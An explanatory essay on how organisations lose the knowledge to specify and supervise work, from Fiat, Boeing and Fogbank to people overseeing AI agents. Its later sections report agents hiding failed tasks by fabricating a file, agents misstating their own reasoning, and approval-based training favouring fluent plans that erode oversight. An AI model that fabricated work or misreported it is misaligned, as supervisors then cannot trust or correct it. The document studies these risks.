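Takeishi, in *Knowledge Partitioning in the Inter-Firm Division of Labor* (2002), tried to measure how a buyer's knowledge affects the quality of a component's design. Japanese car makers often set the requirements for a component and leave the detailed design to a supplier. Takeishi surveyed nine suppliers on 45 such projects, and each supplier described projects for several car makers. The suppliers' engineers rated how much the car maker's engineers knew and how good the finished design was. Takeishi compared each supplier's customers only with one another, so differences in skill between suppliers could not distort the results.

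He distinguished component-specific knowledge, which covers a part's technology, cost and manufacture, from architectural knowledge, which covers how the part fits and works with the rest of the car.

Designs were better when the car maker's engineers knew more. Across all the projects, architectural knowledge mattered more than component-specific knowledge, which had no statistically clear effect of its own. But when the supplier was using a new technology, component-specific knowledge mattered more. Takeishi's explanation is that a supplier can provide the knowledge for an established component, but nobody fully understands a new one yet, so the two companies have to solve its problems together.

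A buyer's ignorance can also affect which goals it chooses. A supplier's sales manager said that one car maker, which had handed over more of its design work, could not evaluate the supplier's most advanced components and always adopted them later than other leading car makers did.

A later survey suggests that car makers lose both component and architectural knowledge when they hand design over to suppliers. The more of the design suppliers did, the less car makers knew about the component. Their architectural knowledge was also lower, even though they still did most of the work of coordinating the parts. One car maker's engineer recalled that designs were very good for the first few years after suppliers took over, but that as his colleagues' knowledge faded, later designs did not improve as expected. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants.

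The ratings have weaknesses. A supplier's engineer who was pleased with a project may have given the customer high marks for both knowledge and results, and the suppliers chose which projects to describe. In the later survey, car makers may have outsourced the components they already understood least.

Car makers that used the same supplier still differed in how much they knew. One that did well on both kinds of knowledge moved engineers between related components, had them write down what they had learned, and ran classes for newcomers. Takeishi asked another car maker how its engineers learned about a component new to them and was told, "They learn from suppliers." He admitted that he could not fully explain how engineers come to understand a part without designing it.

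### Fiat's vague specifications

Fiat outsourced more of its engineering than most car makers. By the end of the 1990s, its suppliers were engineering up to 85% of the components in a new model, measured by value. Fiat planned to specialise in architectural knowledge, as much of the management literature recommended. *Beyond product architecture* (Becker and Zirpoli, 2011) examines what happened, using interviews at Fiat, its research centres and 16 suppliers.

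The plan assumed that the main systems of a car are largely independent, and electronics made that less true. A supplier could once design a catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust gas, more or less separately from the engine. Then car makers added oxygen sensors to the exhaust, and software that used their readings to adjust the fuel supply. Engineers now had to know how all these parts behaved together to design any of them well.

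Most of Fiat's project engineers had only a vague idea of how to design the parts they were buying, so they gave suppliers unclear and incomplete specifications. Fiat then had to pay for redesign and negotiate with suppliers over the cost, and launches slipped. It also sometimes ordered components that performed better than the car required, and it had trouble monitoring suppliers' costs and quality, according to *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing* (Zirpoli and Becker, 2017). A supplier's engineer said that people who had never designed a complex component could never "really control what we do". If he was right, Fiat's authority over those components had become partly nominal.

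Fiat fixed most of the technical problems before its cars went on sale. It could still reach its goals, but so late and at such expense that it had difficulty breaking even on the cars.

The company's research centres still employed people who understood the components in depth, but other people ran the projects. An organisation can therefore have the knowledge it needs while the people who write its specifications lack it.

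Fiat came close to bankruptcy in 2004 and could not afford to take all the work back. It reduced the suppliers' share of engineering to about half, partly by designing the key systems of selected models itself. Outsourcing was probably not its only problem, since its range of models was also shrinking. But managers at Fiat and engineers at its suppliers gave similar accounts of what had gone wrong, which makes it less likely that Fiat was just making excuses.

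### Hart-Smith's warning to Boeing

Hart-Smith, a senior Boeing engineer, warned colleagues of the same danger at a company symposium in February 2001. In *Out-Sourced Profits* (2001), he pointed out that a specification for a supplier has to be more complete and precise than one for a company's own factory, where staff can correct an omission without involving lawyers. He asked where the skill to write such specifications would come from "if there is no continued in-house production from which to learn".

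Hart-Smith used the history of Douglas Aircraft, which had outsourced much of its DC-10 airliner, to describe the risks of outsourcing. Large sections might not fit together at final assembly, because suppliers had already used up the permitted errors in size. The main manufacturer would absorb the cost overruns while its suppliers made the profits, and it would probably have to buy out any sole supplier that got into serious trouble. He still recommended buying from specialists whose machines made more precise parts, provided they had capacity to spare.

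He also thought that accounting hid the cost of outsourcing from executives. Suppose a factory makes ten parts for $100 each. It then outsources five of them at $90 each and spends another $100 on specifications, transport and inspection. The total cost rises from $1,000 to $1,050. But if the accountants treat the extra $100 as overhead and charge it to the five parts still made in the factory, those parts seem to cost $120 each. Outsourcing appears to save $30 a part, so the executives outsource the rest.

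### The 787

Boeing gave its suppliers an unusually large role in designing and building the 787 Dreamliner. By February 2011, the aircraft was billions of dollars over budget and about three years late (Los Angeles Times, 2011). Analysts estimated that Boeing would spend $12 billion to $18 billion more than the $5 billion it had planned, according to a Seattle Times article reposted on Daily Kos.

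Boeing also bought out suppliers, as Hart-Smith had predicted. In 2008 it negotiated to buy Vought Aircraft's half of a joint venture that assembled the centre of the fuselage. FlightGlobal reported that a supply-chain breakdown had already helped to delay the first delivery by at least 15 months. In July 2009 Boeing agreed to pay about $580 million for the Vought plant that made the rear fuselage, and released Vought from repaying money Boeing had advanced (Boeing, 2009). That December it bought the other half of the joint venture, according to All Things Boeing's *Boeing acquires Alenia's stake in Global Aeronautica* (2009). Jim Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, admitted, "We went too much with outsourcing."

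These events fit the warning closely, but they don't show that Boeing had forgotten how to specify an aircraft. Sorscher, in *Market Discipline for the Boeing 787*, notes that Boeing had also outsourced much of its previous airliner, the 777. In his view, the difference was that Boeing had spent heavily on the 777 to bring everyone involved into joint design and manufacturing teams that could respond quickly to problems. Money was also a factor. Vought's chief executive said the 787's financial demands were outgrowing what a company of Vought's size could support.

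Kotha and Srikanth (2013), in *Managing a Global Partnership Model*, found that Boeing's remedies were largely meant to give it a better view of its partners' work and knowledge. Boeing brought some staff together in one place, set up a central support centre and used its bargaining power to push partners to change. These measures suggest that the main problem was poor coordination rather than lost knowledge, since a better view would not have been enough if Boeing's engineers no longer knew what to change. Boeing also took some work back, which would help with either problem.

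Zirpoli and Becker object that explanations based on coordination leave out what companies stop learning when they stop doing the work. They mention the 787 as an example, but their own evidence comes from Fiat.

Boeing may still have lacked some knowledge. Vought made the rear fuselage mainly from composites, such as plastic reinforced with carbon fibre, and Boeing said buying the plant would strengthen its ability to develop and produce large composite structures. If Boeing had too little of that ability before, it was closer to never having learned the skill (never-skilling) than to having lost it (deskilling), because building metal fuselages could have taught it only part of what it needed.

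Boeing had people who understood the risks of outsourcing. The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003) reports that the engineers and managers who first heard Hart-Smith's lecture received it well, though his views were far from those of the company's leaders. Boeing's mistake was in how it divided the work. Its choice of what to build seems to have been sound, since the 787 sold well once Boeing could deliver it.

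### The intelligent customer

Nuclear regulators set standards for how much of this knowledge companies must keep. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the operator of a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer" for any work that could affect safety. The operator must have enough expertise of its own to know what work it needs, specify it, supervise the contractor and judge the result. It remains responsible for the site's safety even when contractors do the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same term in its safety guidance.

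Suppose an operator hires a contractor to replace a cooling pump. The operator's staff have to know what pressures and temperatures the pump must withstand in an accident, check the contractor's calculations, and refuse a pump that isn't good enough. They also have to recognise when a change to the pump would affect another safety system, but they don't need to be able to build the pump themselves.

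The duty depends on people being able to keep the knowledge to specify work without doing it, but it does not prove that they can. Nuclear operators also have an advantage over many buyers, because they run the plant every day and see how its equipment behaves. The duty could still fail as Fiat's arrangements did if an operator employed the right experts but had other people write the specifications.

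### When the links between parts change

A firm's architectural knowledge seems able to last after it outsources production if the product is stable. For established components, the car makers Takeishi studied did well mainly by understanding how a part fitted into the car, and could rely on the supplier for much of the rest. If neither the component nor the parts around it change much, what a buyer learned years ago remains useful.

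New technology makes that knowledge less reliable. In *Knowledge-partitioning and inter-firm innovation*, Lee and Veloso studied patents on car emission controls from 1970 to 1998. They found that car makers moved beyond architectural knowledge to invent components whenever the task became uncertain. This suggests they thought they needed to know more at such times, though patent counts cannot show whether their specifications improved.

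A buyer also has to notice when the links between parts have changed, and may need component-specific knowledge to do so. An engineer who remembered exactly how catalytic converters were specified before oxygen sensors would still have left out how the converter had to work with the engine's software. The supplier might have pointed out the omission, but Fiat would have needed someone on the project who could tell whether the supplier was right.

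## Production knowledge lost between generations

A car maker that has forgotten how brakes work can still buy them from a supplier, but if nobody has made a product for many years, there may be no supplier left. The drawings and instructions are still on file, but the people who used them have retired, and what they never wrote down is lost. Managers may discover the loss only when they need a new batch. Bainbridge worried about later generations of operators in plants that kept running, whereas here the work stopped.

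### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, carried on US Navy submarine missiles. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, that sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb and helps the first set off the second. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. It stopped production after the last warheads were complete, and by 2000 only a small pilot plant remained.

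That year the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, started a programme to make the W76 last another 20 to 30 years. The programme needed new Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made and that almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left.

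The agency's managers were aware of this. They listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks and planned three precautions:

- They would open a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and it opened about a year late, after the contractor underestimated how long training and calibration would take and the two sides disagreed about safety rules.
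- They would test the process in the pilot plant in the meantime. This work lapsed after 2003, when the agency moved the money to other weapons, and resumed in 2004 on a smaller scale than planned.
- They would consider a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make. They dropped the idea, partly because they were confident that they could make Fogbank again, having made it before. The Navy also preferred a material that had worked in nuclear tests, and computer models could not yet prove that the substitute would behave in the same way.

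In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, but still could not produce usable material in time. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. These problems cost $69 million, including $22 million to fix production and $23 million to develop the substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant in Texas and its technicians ready while they had no new warheads to assemble.

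Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead's nuclear components, published an explanation in 2009. As TWZ recounts it, engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their Fogbank was purer than the original, but the warhead needed an impurity that the old purification process had never fully removed. The impurity slightly changed the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that change. The original makers had never documented the impurity or controlled how much remained. Once the new team understood this, it worked out the right amount and added it deliberately.

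The agency denied having forgotten the recipe in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made the job harder. The denial is partly fair, because engineers rebuilt the process from the records, and the fact they lacked was one nobody had known. Asking the retired makers might not have helped, because they had a process that worked without knowing everything that made it work. The missing fact was therefore not tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. The surest way to preserve the process would have been to keep making Fogbank in the same way.

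GAO mostly blames poor management, and points out that the new plant's late opening matches the warhead's one-year delay almost exactly. Poor management and lost experience are compatible explanations, because the agency needed time to practise after losing its experienced staff, then lost half of that time by mismanaging the project.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Twelve years before the Code Blue, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons as a whole depend on knowledge that can die out, because designers pass on much of what they know in person. If design stopped and nobody trained successors, the weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented". People could build them again but would have to reinvent a good deal of the work.

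MacKenzie and Spinardi make a later version of the argument in *Knowing Machines*, drawing on interviews with nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models were approximations. The designers relied on judgement they had acquired by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing how their designs performed in tests.

Attempts to copy the first American bombs are more telling, because the copiers had excellent information. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description and diagram. When the physicist Yuli Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the first Soviet design centre, someone questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

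Britain had even more information to work from, because more than 20 members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them afterwards helped compile a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The explosive charges shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The copy took five years, longer than the original had taken, and by the end the British had changed the design.

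British planners knew a lot about the finished product, but they also badly underestimated how many staff the work would need. In 1944 they expected an atomic research establishment, covering reactors as well as weapons, to need fewer than 400. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The two figures may not cover exactly the same work, but the gap is still very large.

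MacKenzie and Spinardi raise several objections to their own case. Most of these countries also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, so the length of a programme does not show how hard the design was. The knowledge the copiers lacked may have been ordinary engineering knowledge that was written down in other fields. The designers they interviewed may have stressed judgement because most of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, although the few who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered. Three of the four countries known to have moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb after the United States did so faster than the Americans, which suggests that written knowledge is more useful for that step. A country starting again could also buy machines that do what people once did by hand and recruit from civil nuclear power.

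These cases are also difficult to apply to lost skills. The Soviet engineers had never built a bomb, so their struggles show how hard it is to pass on a skill through documents, whereas an organisation that used to do the work has old products to examine and probably some staff who remember parts of it. Fogbank is a closer test. It supports MacKenzie and Spinardi on how difficult recovery can be, and the trouble arose after much less than two generations of inactivity. But the agency recovered the ability within a decade of deciding to try.

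### The gap before the Astute submarine

Submarine builders can lose skills even if they never close the shipyard. Suppose an engineer works from the age of 25 to 60. If her country starts a new class of submarine every ten years, she will see three or four programmes begin and can lead the last of them with plenty of experience. If it starts one every 25 years, only two in five such engineers will see a second programme begin. Most of the people in charge of each new class will then be doing the job for the first time.

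Britain left a long gap after the Cold War between its Vanguard and Astute classes of nuclear submarines. In *Learning from Experience* (2011), the research organisation RAND reviewed the Astute programme for the Ministry of Defence, using earlier reports and interviews with programme managers and shipyard staff. It found that the country's ability to design and build submarines had withered during the gap, which made the Astute slower and more expensive to produce. The ministry had not foreseen this, and its cost and time estimates left out rebuilding those skills.

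The gap was one of several causes. The ministry had also cut its own professional staff and transferred responsibilities to companies that were not ready for them, much like the buyers who outsourced too much. It also wrongly assumed that three-dimensional design software would save labour. RAND had no similar programme without a gap to compare with the Astute, so it is hard to say how much of the extra cost came from lost skills.

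A government might sensibly stop building submarines for some years if it counts the cost of relearning when it decides, and RAND did not conclude that Britain should have kept building them regardless. The United States had a warning in time to consider that cost. In 2007, for the first time, it had no nuclear submarine design under way. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) suggested two ways to get through the gap. The Navy could start designing the next class early and spread the work over a longer period, or pay to keep more designers than it needed at the time.

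### Schedules for an ability that has gone

All these planners had to judge how long something would take, which is part of setting a feasible goal. To make a better estimate, British ministers and officials needed to know who could still design a submarine and roughly how long it takes to train people who can't, but not how to weld a hull.

The Fogbank managers had that kind of information and still set a schedule with no margin for delay. Their own agency's review of an earlier warhead programme, the W87, had warned against assuming that something could be repeated just because it had been done before. Experience of the work might have helped them more than another report. The original team had run into similar production failures, and a manager who remembered them might have asked for more than two years of practice.

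The same GAO audit contains a clearer case of a bad goal. The agency was refurbishing the B61 bomb and wanted to reuse a plastic from the old bombs, but the plastic failed under certain conditions, so the agency spent $11 million trying to develop a better one. The requirement that the bomb work under those conditions dated from the 1960s, and the armed forces no longer used the bomb that way. US Strategic Command, which sets such requirements, should have reviewed this one in 2001 and 2002. It didn't tell the agency that the requirement was unnecessary until two years later, and it took another two years to change the requirement so that the old plastic was good enough.

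In this case, Strategic Command was asking for something its own forces no longer needed, and the engineers who did the work could not tell this from the specification. Although nobody had forgotten how to do anything, the specification lacked the goal-setter's knowledge of how people used the bomb.

The B61 programme also shows how a bad schedule can look good. In 2001 the laboratories and factories said they could deliver the first refurbished bomb by September 2008. The agency chose June 2006 instead, to keep the factories free for the W76. It finished the whole programme on time in November 2008, but only because the requirement changed, dismantled bombs supplied the plastic, and the government cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. Someone who saw only the completion date might have set the next schedule the same way.

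### Rebuilding a lost ability

Fogbank has been back in production since 2008, and the agency described the new material as "as good as, if not better than, the original product". The agency has an interest in saying so, but its engineers clearly understand the impurity better than their predecessors did. They know that it matters and can control it. They had to find out why the process worked in order to restart it after the break, whereas their predecessors had made the material successfully for years without needing to know.

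Goal-setters can therefore be too pessimistic about a lost ability as well as too confident. NukeWatch, a group that wants eventual disarmament, says in *Curating the Stockpile* that people used the loss of Fogbank to argue that refurbishing old warheads would not work in the long run and that the country should design new ones. It thinks the agency only had to give Fogbank some priority. If so, a temporary production problem nearly became a reason to choose a different and much larger goal.

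The Astute's builders also recovered, with help from the American submarine builder Electric Boat. But the governments that needed Fogbank and the Astute could pay for delays and had no easy alternative. Auditors rarely study abilities that nobody tried to revive, so these successes are weak evidence of how often recovery is possible or affordable.

### Entry-level work and AI

Many of the people who will set goals in 2045 are now in their first jobs. If AI takes over the tasks that would have taught them the work, they would never learn it, a problem known as never-skilling. This would be harder to notice than a factory closing because output might keep rising.

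Fan distinguishes people who use AI to apply skills they already have from people who are still forming those skills. Records of AI use mostly cover the first group. They show what people produced with AI, but not what they could have done without it. An employer who looked only at these records could keep believing that its workforce had skills it had lost, as the submarine planners did.

Fan cites economic models by Ide (2025), Garicano and Rayo (2025) and Afrouzi and colleagues (2026) in which automating entry-level tasks removes the way junior staff acquire tacit skill. There is some early evidence that fewer people are getting the chance to learn this way. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which Fan also cites, link AI adoption to declines in junior hiring.

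A fall in hiring doesn't by itself mean a shortage of capable supervisors. Suppose a company used to hire 100 juniors a year and eventually promote ten of them. If it now hires 50, it can still find ten to promote, though it has fewer to choose from. What those 50 learn matters more than how many are hired, and hiring figures don't measure it.

Studies of learners give some reason for concern. In trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

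Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their results improved on unsupervised work but got worse under supervision. Other things may have changed over the same period, but the pattern is consistent with students handing in AI's answers. A head teacher who saw only the unsupervised results would have thought students were learning more.

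These studies tested execution, meaning whether people could do a task or remember what they had studied. Fan concludes that no existing evidence can show whether AI is weakening skills across the population. The effect on goal-setting will take even longer to appear, because people who started work after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 have worked for four years at most, and few of them set goals for others yet.

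## Supervisors who learn about the work from the system they supervise

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber wrote that a political master faces trained officials as a dilettante faces experts. A new minister can overrule any official in the department, but most of what he knows about the options comes from those officials. Someone who directs AI agents may be in much the same position if the agents propose what to do, explain why and report how it went.

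### Formal and real authority

Weber also noted that officials can control much of an administration without owning any of it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how this happens. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

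In the model, a supervisor chooses among several projects that look alike at first. At least one is so bad that she would rather do nothing than choose blindly. She learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and her subordinate learns this with probability e. If she knows, she chooses her favourite, which is worth 1 to her. If only he knows, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth α to her on average, and she approves it. If neither knows, they do nothing and she gets 0.

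The number α measures congruence, meaning how well the option he prefers serves her. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that they both prefer the same project.

Finding out takes effort. Suppose it costs her E²/2, a simple case of the rising costs that Aghion and Tirole allow. Her payoff is then

E + (1 − E)eα − E²/2.

A little more effort gains her the difference between 1 and the αe she could expect if she left the matter to him. The extra effort costs her E, so her best choice is

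E = 1 − αe.

She should therefore look into the options less when her subordinate knows more or when his preferences are closer to hers. With α at 0.9, the numbers are:

| | Subordinate knows the options half the time (e = 0.5) | Subordinate always knows them (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's best effort, E | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Share of decisions the subordinate makes | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| Share in which nobody knows and nothing happens | 0.225 | 0 |
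| Supervisor's payoff | 0.60 | 0.905 |

With the better subordinate, the supervisor has real authority over only one decision in ten, but she is 50% better off. She can therefore rationally choose to hold authority in name only. In this model, she stays ignorant because she has someone good to defer to, and learning more would not be worth her time. This reverses the usual worry that a supervisor loses her understanding of the work and then has to defer.

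She can also lose a lot by misjudging α. Suppose she believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.3, so she puts in an effort of 0.10. Her payoff is 0.365. If she had known the true value, she would have put in 0.70 and got 0.545.

### Whether she would find out

A supervisor who checks one decision in ten should discover this mistake fairly soon. If α is 0.3, she and her subordinate prefer different projects seven times out of ten, so if she faced such decisions repeatedly, she would find the first disagreement after about 14 of them on average.

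But this works only if she learns about the projects from a source other than him. If she learns by asking him, and he describes his favourite as the best for her, she could check every decision and never find one she disagrees with.

Aghion and Tirole also consider when a subordinate would want to help his supervisor learn. If she knows the options, she picks her favourite. If she doesn't, he gets his own favourite whenever he knows the options. If her favourite is worth 90% as much to him as his own, a subordinate who knows the options half the time gains by helping her, but one who always knows them loses, so the best-informed subordinate has the least reason to teach her.

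The model assumes that the supervisor knows α, that α never changes, and that she and her subordinate each learn either everything about the projects or nothing. In the model, he also works harder when she overrules him less, which gives her another reason to leave him alone. The example above omits this effect because it holds his knowledge fixed. An AI system presumably doesn't lose motivation when its user overrules it, so this reason is weaker for people who supervise AI.

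Choosing a project is a kind of goal-setting, but the supervisor in the model always knows what she values once she has the facts. Real goal-setters may also have to work out what they value.

### If disuse makes learning harder

Aghion and Tirole do not consider what happens if a supervisor gets worse at investigating because she seldom does it. They mention the opposite possibility, that supervisors get better at monitoring with experience. The following extension is only an illustration. Suppose disuse multiplies the cost of her effort by *c*. Her best effort falls to (1 − αe)/*c*, and her payoff becomes

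αe + (1 − αe)²/(2*c*).

With a subordinate who always knows the options, this gives:

| Cost of learning, *c* | Payoff if α = 0.9 | Payoff if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.423 |
| 4 | 0.901 | 0.361 |

As long as the subordinate's choices suit her, she is barely affected even if learning takes four times as much effort. She has no reason to spend time keeping up her skills and would hardly notice losing them. The loss becomes serious only when α falls, perhaps because she has a new subordinate or her own aims have changed. By then, investigating as much as she needs to takes too much effort.

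### Developers and their agents' plans

Some evidence on AI fits the model's prediction that people look at the work less when their subordinate is better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise AI agents. Many drew up a plan with the agent before it started. Afterwards, several judged the work largely by the plan, treating it as a faithful account of what the agent had done. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked. Another developer thought the agent was wrong about its own reasons about 10% of the time, and was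 so confident that a user could not tell.

Reading a plan is much quicker than reading code, and these developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which limited the damage an error could do. One developer approved every line instead of relying on the plan, because colleagues made decisions that depended on that developer knowing exactly how the code worked. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews are evidence of what developers do, but not of how many mistakes they miss as a result.

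Developers trusted agents most on the work they knew least about. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of Go. A supervisor who lacks the background to interpret what she sees can put a lot of effort into checking and still learn little.

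Some of the planning came closer to goal-setting. One developer would write a specification, have an agent research the problem, and then question the agent until he or she understood enough. Another agent then turned the results into instructions for the agent that would write the code. The developer set the original goal but refined it using facts from the agents.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They gave people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

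In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, and two-thirds of them could consult an AI chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer about four times out of five.

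On these figures, access to the chatbot would raise the average score as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time, assuming people used it the same way whatever its accuracy. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

More worryingly, people with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when it gave them more wrong answers. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the supervisor can decide sensibly when to defer because she knows whether she understands the options. A supervisor who mistakes the system's answer for her own understanding can't make that decision sensibly.

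These experiments measured execution, since people were solving puzzles someone else had set. They also lasted minutes, so they can't show whether people's own reasoning gets worse.

### Time pressure and accountability

Dirk Lindebaum and his colleagues have made a similar argument about managers in the *Academy of Management Review*, a journal of theory. According to Dunham (2026), in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*, they use "epistemic deskilling" to mean a gradual loss of the ability to make decisions when people hand too much of their thinking to AI. Lindebaum gives the example of a manager who asks a chatbot to solve a problem in her team instead of talking to the people involved. She gets an answer sooner but misses the first-hand experience that would help her diagnose the next problem. He also thinks AI can capture only knowledge that someone has codified,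 which leaves out tacit knowledge.

Lindebaum expects this to happen mostly under time pressure. He is more hopeful about managers who know they will be accountable for a decision, because they have a reason to think it through. His team calls this path "epistemic upskilling".

Shaw and Nave tested conditions close to both of these. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle did not make people consult the chatbot more often, and it made little difference to how often they followed wrong advice (72% with the limit, 75% without). But in the pooled data from their three experiments, people under time pressure were less likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one. Time pressure may therefore do more to stop people correcting AI than to make them consult it.

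In another experiment, some people earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people who got neither the money nor the feedback. This supports Lindebaum's view that people can be more careful when they have a stake in the result, though even the paid group followed most of the wrong advice. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, it is unclear how much each one helped. Managers seldom get such quick feedback on their goals.

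### Asking AI what to value

A goal-setter could also let AI decide what matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might mislead her about which species live there, lead her to put economic needs first even though she doesn't believe they should come first, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

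Sharma and colleagues rated how likely each conversation was to have such effects. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, and fewer than one conversation in a thousand received it. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones. In some of the relationship conversations, people asked the AI exactly what to write to a partner and apparently sent it word for word. A few later expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

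This is one of the few studies of AI that examine the choice of goals as well as the means of reaching them. It suggests that people rarely hand over value judgements to an extreme degree, at least within a single conversation. The researchers could not follow people for months, and they mostly measured potential harm because they could rarely see what people did next. They studied private users, so the results are weak evidence about managers or ministers. The two lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

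Sharma and colleagues also suggest a way to tell which losses of skill matter. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needed that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still controls where she goes. By the same test, a hospital director loses little if she forgets how to perform surgery, but a lot if she can no longer tell whether a shorter queue means healthier patients.

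### When approval becomes a training signal

Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could turn careless supervision into a feedback loop. A tired supervisor approves plans that sound fluent, and the developer counts her approvals as successes. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which give the next supervisor less reason to think. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α would fall because the supervisor had stopped checking plans carefully, just as her skills were declining.

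Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have no data showing the whole loop at work. Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence for one part of it. They found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A model that scores answers during training also sometimes rated answers with this potential above the alternatives, although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

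AI agents can also give false reports. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Guo and colleagues in which agents that could not complete a task hid the failure, for example by fabricating a file. A supervisor who relied on its report would believe the agent had done the work.

### Whether AI can inform supervisors better than people did

Reports from human subordinates were often bad. American commanders in Vietnam inflated their counts of enemy dead, and UBS's risk reports left out about $50 billion of securities. An AI system can answer a supervisor's questions at any hour and in as much detail as she wants. She can also check its answers by asking a second system the same question. Checking a human deputy this way every day would probably cause resentment.

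No published study seems to have compared supervisors who rely on reports from AI with those who rely on reports from people, so the evidence for this reply is indirect. People in Shaw and Nave's experiments did much better when the chatbot was right. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had agents diagram how data moved through a large change, which made it easier to see whether the main parts were there and properly connected. The experiments on code comprehension found that engineers who ask AI for explanations can learn about as much as those who work without it.

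But an explanation that saves effort may also teach less. Yao cites research by Melumad and Yun in which people who learned about a subject from AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, because the AI had already combined the information for them. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but doubt that they are enough. Explanations can be wrong, and people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. Using explanations well also takes critical thinking, which Mitchell and colleagues believe AI use weakens.

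Comparing several systems can help a supervisor notice what she doesn't know. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who had several agents work on a plan and used their disagreements to find gaps and weak assumptions. Some also had an agent interview them about details they had left out. Disagreement seems to make people think more carefully. Yao cites a study by Abdel-Karim and colleagues in which doctors reflected more critically when an AI system contradicted their assessment and more shallowly when it agreed.

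Agreement between systems is harder to interpret. One of Dhanorkar's developers gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more if they agreed. Suppose each agent is wrong about 10 questions in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one question, and they will disagree about 18. But if they learned from similar data, they might give the same wrong answer to eight questions and disagree about only four. The supervisor would see fewer disagreements and feel safer, but eight times as many errors would get past her. Investors made the same kind of mistake before 2008 when they underestimated how often mortgages would default together.

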